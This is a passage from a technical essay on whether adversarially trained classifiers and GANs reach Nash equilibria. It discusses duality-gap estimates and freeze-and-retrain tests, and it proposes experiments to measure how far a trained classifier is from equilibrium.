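Robust overfitting makes the gap on training images a poor guide, so a useful measurement has to use new images. In the run by Wang and colleagues, robust accuracy on training images reached 94.67%, so the gap in the error rate on those images could be at most 5.33 percentage points, provided PGD found the worst perturbations.

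The gap can also approach zero in a game that has no equilibrium. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that min max can equal max min without a Nash equilibrium. This happens, for example, with cross-entropy loss when some network classifies every input correctly under every allowed attack and its weights can grow without limit.

### Why estimates are lower bounds

Nobody can compute either half of the gap exactly for a typical deep network, because one half requires finding exact worst-case perturbations and the other requires finding the global minimum of a non-convex training problem.

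Any specific alternative still gives a lower bound. If a stronger attack finds the perturbations δ̃ and retraining finds the weights w̃, the gap is at least

$$f(w,\tilde\delta)-f(\tilde w,\delta).$$

A clearly positive value shows that the pair is not an equilibrium. A value near zero could mean that the pair is close to an equilibrium, or that the attack and the retraining both missed better choices.

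Robustness tests already estimate how much the attacker could gain by changing its attack. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Estimating how much the classifier could gain by changing its strategy requires a different experiment.

### Freezing the perturbations and retraining

A freeze-and-retrain test keeps the perturbations fixed and trains a new classifier on them. For an adversarially trained network, the test could go as follows.

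1. Compute perturbations against the network for two new sets of images, and freeze them.
2. Train a replacement classifier on one of the perturbed sets, starting either from the original weights or from scratch.
3. Compare the losses of the original and the replacement on the other perturbed set.
4. Attack the replacement afresh to measure its robust accuracy.

If the replacement has a lower loss in step 3, the original network and its perturbations are not a Nash equilibrium. If the replacement has also lost its robustness, the original network's position depended on the attacker continuing to respond. A control run should continue adversarial training for the same number of steps, because any network might improve a little with more training. The test takes fairly little compute because the replacement trains without new attacks.

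Researchers have trained networks on fixed adversarial data for other reasons. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them as that class and trained new networks on them, which still classified many ordinary test images correctly. Fowl and co-authors (2021) kept the correct labels and found that training on adversarial images could badly damage accuracy on clean ones. Both results show that a classifier can learn to rely on patterns an attack added. But the perturbations came from attacks on ordinarily trained networks, so these experiments don't test whether adversarial training had reached an equilibrium.

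### Why a robust classifier can fail the test

Take a game in which the defender chooses x, the attacker chooses y, and the payoff is

$$f(x,y)=-\tfrac12x^2+3xy-\tfrac32y^2 .$$

The attacker's best response is y = x, which makes the worst-case payoff x². The defender's most robust choice is therefore x = 0, and the attacker responds with y = 0. If y then stays fixed at 0, the payoff becomes −½x², so x = 0 fails the test because the defender can lower the payoff by moving in either direction. If retraining moves the defender to x = 2, the payoff falls from 0 to −2, but the defender becomes less robust because the worst-case payoff rises from 0 to 4.

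The pair (0, 0) is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Gidel et al. and Jin et al. both regard a Stackelberg equilibrium as the goal of adversarial training. By that standard, a network that fails the test for a Nash equilibrium may still have reached the goal of its training.

A classifier that belongs to a Nash equilibrium can still fail the test. For example, the SLAR classifier w = 0 fails on unperturbed data. A failed test therefore rules out only the tested pair of classifier and perturbation. To rule out every pure equilibrium that contains the classifier, the replacement must also have a lower worst-case loss than the original.

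In some games, no single classifier can be at an equilibrium. In the triangle game with three classes, for example, the Nash gap is at least 1/3 unless the players randomise.

Passing the test doesn't imply robustness either, so robust accuracy has to be measured separately. The same classifier, w = 0, passes when it faces the equilibrium perturbation, although its predictions are useless.

A graded version of the test could separate these cases better. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) proposes a "proximal" equilibrium, in which the player who moves second may respond to a deviation but is penalized for moving far. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) explains that a very large penalty gives a Nash equilibrium and zero penalty gives a Stackelberg equilibrium. For classifiers, one could let the attacker adjust the frozen perturbations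 by a limited amount during retraining. The smallest adjustment that stops the retrained network from improving on the original would show how much the original depends on the attacker's response.

### Tests on generative adversarial networks

The most direct evidence comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real ones.

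Farnia and Ozdaglar ran a freeze-and-retrain test on three types of GAN, each trained on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six experiments, the generator's loss fell rapidly and its images deteriorated. The networks had therefore not reached a Nash equilibrium before the freeze, even though they were producing good images.

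They also prove that some GAN games have no Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, the real data are numbers from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, and the generator can shift its own bell curve but can't make its standard deviation larger than 1. Its best choice is a standard deviation of 1 and a centre of zero. The real numbers then lie further from zero on average, so the best discriminator in a Wasserstein GAN gives each number x the score |x|. If that discriminator stays fixed, the generator can lower its loss without limit by moving its numbers further from zero. A shift of 5 lowers the loss from 0.80 to −3.40 but makes the match with the real data much worse.

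The example depends on the generator being unable to reproduce the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar show that a Nash equilibrium exists for the standard types of GAN when the generator can reproduce the data. Similarly, a classifier that makes no errors under any allowed attack forms a Nash equilibrium with every attack when the payoff is the error count, because its loss can't go any lower. No known network comes close to zero errors under attack on CIFAR-10.

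In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) examined the gradients around trained GANs by computing eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how both players' gradients change when either player's weights change. Small disturbances die out if the eigenvalues have positive real parts, and the weights rotate as they return if there are also imaginary parts. For the game with x and y above, the eigenvalues are about 1 ± 2.24i, so gradient training with small steps spirals inward to (0, 0).

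They also measured the curvature of each player's loss with the other player fixed. In the same example, the defender's curvature is −1, so the defender is not at a minimum. Berard and colleagues found the same combination in real GANs. They tested two types of GAN on three datasets and saw rotation throughout, and most of the trained networks were at stable points. But the generator was always at a saddle point, where its loss could still fall in some direction. The GANs performed well anyway, so Berard and colleagues question whether a good generator needs a Nash equilibrium.

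In *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) estimated the Nash gap, which they call the duality gap. At a given point in training, they copied both networks and trained each copy for a fixed number of steps against the other player's frozen original. They used separate data for training the originals, training the copies and computing the gap, so that neither player benefited from memorised examples.

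On simple mixtures of Gaussians, the estimated gap went to zero in stable runs and oscillated or grew in unstable ones. When a generator ended up producing only one digit, the gap was steady but well above zero, which is evidence that a flat curve doesn't mean equilibrium. On CIFAR-10, a GAN had an estimated gap of 0.21 with spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change, and 2.36 without it.

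The generator's loss against a discriminator trained specifically to beat it is one part of the Nash gap, and it tracked image quality more reliably than the full gap did. For four GANs, its correlation with a standard image-quality score was between 0.85 and 0.94, while the full gap's correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.94. This loss corresponds to the worst-case loss of a classifier, so the Nash gap would be a poor substitute for robust accuracy.

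Grnarova and colleagues also prove that, with networks of unlimited capacity, a small gap implies that the generated data closely match the real data. For classifiers, a small gap does not guarantee low error, because the error at equilibrium can be high.

Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, point out that an estimate of the duality gap can be near zero at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. This can happen because a copy that starts exactly where its gradient is zero never moves during retraining. In the game with x and y, retraining from x = 0 would miss the defender's possible gain. To avoid this, Sidheekh and colleagues add a small random change to the copy's weights before training it. If x starts at 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, x grows by 10% per step and passes 1 within 50 steps.

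The size of the replacement networks also matters. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) tested trained GANs against opponents of varying complexity. One method that trains mixtures of networks remained almost unexploitable even against the most complex opponents. A classifier's gap could similarly be small if replacements must have the same architecture but large if they can be bigger, so a published estimate should state which replacements it allows.

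### The missing measurements for classifiers

A limited literature search found no estimate of the full Nash gap, no freeze-and-retrain test and no study of rotation for an adversarially trained image classifier. Such work may exist, but it isn't a standard part of robustness research. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) has a similar aim. It trains a classifier and an attack network against each other "until convergence or Nash-equilibrium is reached", but evaluates them on two-dimensional shapes using their loss and the number of misclassified points. Neither measures how much either player could gain by deviating.

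The curvature tests would need some changes for classifiers. A GAN's weights can usually move in any direction, but an attacker has a perturbation budget, and the best perturbation often lies at the edge of that budget. The gradient there can be nonzero as long as it points out of the allowed region. ReLU units also have kinks, where curvature is undefined. Freeze-and-retrain avoids both problems because it needs only the classifier's loss on fixed inputs.

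Saved copies of the network could provide a lower bound with even less computation. Researchers could test copies from earlier and later in training on the perturbations made for the current network. If any copy has a lower loss, the current pair is not an equilibrium. If the copies that do best come from regularly spaced points in training, training may be cycling. Grnarova and colleagues tried saved copies for GANs. Sidheekh and colleagues object that the best deviation may never have appeared during training, which would make the bound weak, though still valid.

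### Why moving weights prove little

The non-convergence theorem for the SLAR game is about weights that never settle. A deep network's weights can also keep moving when there is no attacker, so their movement alone does not show that an attacker is the cause. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) points out that ordinary training need not converge in weight space, although some properties of the learned function can settle into a stable distribution.

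Some weight changes leave every prediction unchanged, such as doubling the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and halving the next layer's weights. Noise from random batches can also keep the weights moving around a minimum. Even OAT's weights kept moving in the MNIST experiment of Balcan and colleagues, although OAT has no opponent to respond to.

Weights that stop moving don't prove that a network is at an equilibrium. *Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, October 2026) proposes adding a damping force to training so that oscillations die out. Its theorem guarantees that they die out near a stationary point whatever its curvature, and this includes saddle points where one player could still gain. The paper tests the method on toy problems and GANs.

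A better test would track the network's predictions on a fixed set of images and repeat the run with a smaller learning rate. The smaller rate should reduce movement caused by noise but not a cycle caused by full best responses.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would start with a linear classifier on SLAR data, where the answer is known from theory, and change one condition at a time. Using new examples at every training step would rule out robust overfitting. Because the experimenters would choose the features, they could measure how much a deep network relies on each one by replacing that feature's value with its value from the opposite class and counting how many predictions change.

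Every setting needs the same measurements: both halves of the Nash gap on new data, robust accuracy, reliance on the planted features, and changes in predictions between rounds. Comparing runs that take one gradient step per attack with runs that fully refit the network would show whether slow updates protect it, as they do linear classifiers.

| Condition | Settings | Possible result | What it would imply |
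|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps per attack | 1, 2, 5, 20 and a full refit, for linear and deep networks | Deep networks also lose robustness and start to alternate as the steps increase | The non-convergence result extends, and standard training avoids the cycle by updating slowly |
| | | Deep networks stay robust even with full refits | The cycle depends on the classifier being linear |
| Correlation between features | 0 to 0.9 | The gap stays small, but the network uses features with small class averages | An equilibrium can survive without the rule that such features get zero weight |
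| | | The gap grows, even for linear classifiers | Training or the choice of perturbations is at fault |
| Number of classes | 2, 3 and 10 | The gap opens with three classes and closes if the attacker maximises the margin loss | Cross-entropy was misleading the attacker |
| | | The gap closes only when the players randomise | Single networks have no equilibrium |
| Hidden layers | 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 | The gap and the cycles barely change | Linear theory is a good guide to depth |
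| | | The gap grows with depth | Non-linearity creates gains that linear theory misses |

The theorem of Meunier and colleagues for linear classifiers doesn't assume independent features, so the implication holds for correlated ones. A persistent gap could arise because the attacker uses a fixed perturbation, but not because the classifier needs to randomise.

The results for depth would be the hardest to interpret, because retraining may find worse replacements as networks get deeper, which would make the estimated gap too small. A small game could show how large this error is. Suppose two robust features take the values −2 and 2, six weak features take the values −1 and 1, and the attacker may shift each feature by −1, 0 or 1. There are only 6² × 5⁶ = 562,500 possible perturbed inputs, so a computer can find every worst-case perturbation exactly. It can also count how often each class appears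 at each perturbed input, which gives the lowest loss any classifier could reach and therefore an upper bound on the gap. The true gap must lie between the estimate from retraining and this upper bound.

Changing one condition at a time could miss effects that appear only in combination, so the last experiment should combine a deep network, ten classes and correlated features. Researchers could run the freeze-and-retrain test on an existing robust CIFAR-10 network without waiting for the other experiments. If the replacement's loss fell sharply and its robustness disappeared, the network would resemble the GANs that Farnia and Ozdaglar tested. If neither that replacement nor several larger ones, trained from different starting points, lowered the loss on new images, that would be the first direct evidence that a deep classifier is close to a Nash equilibrium.
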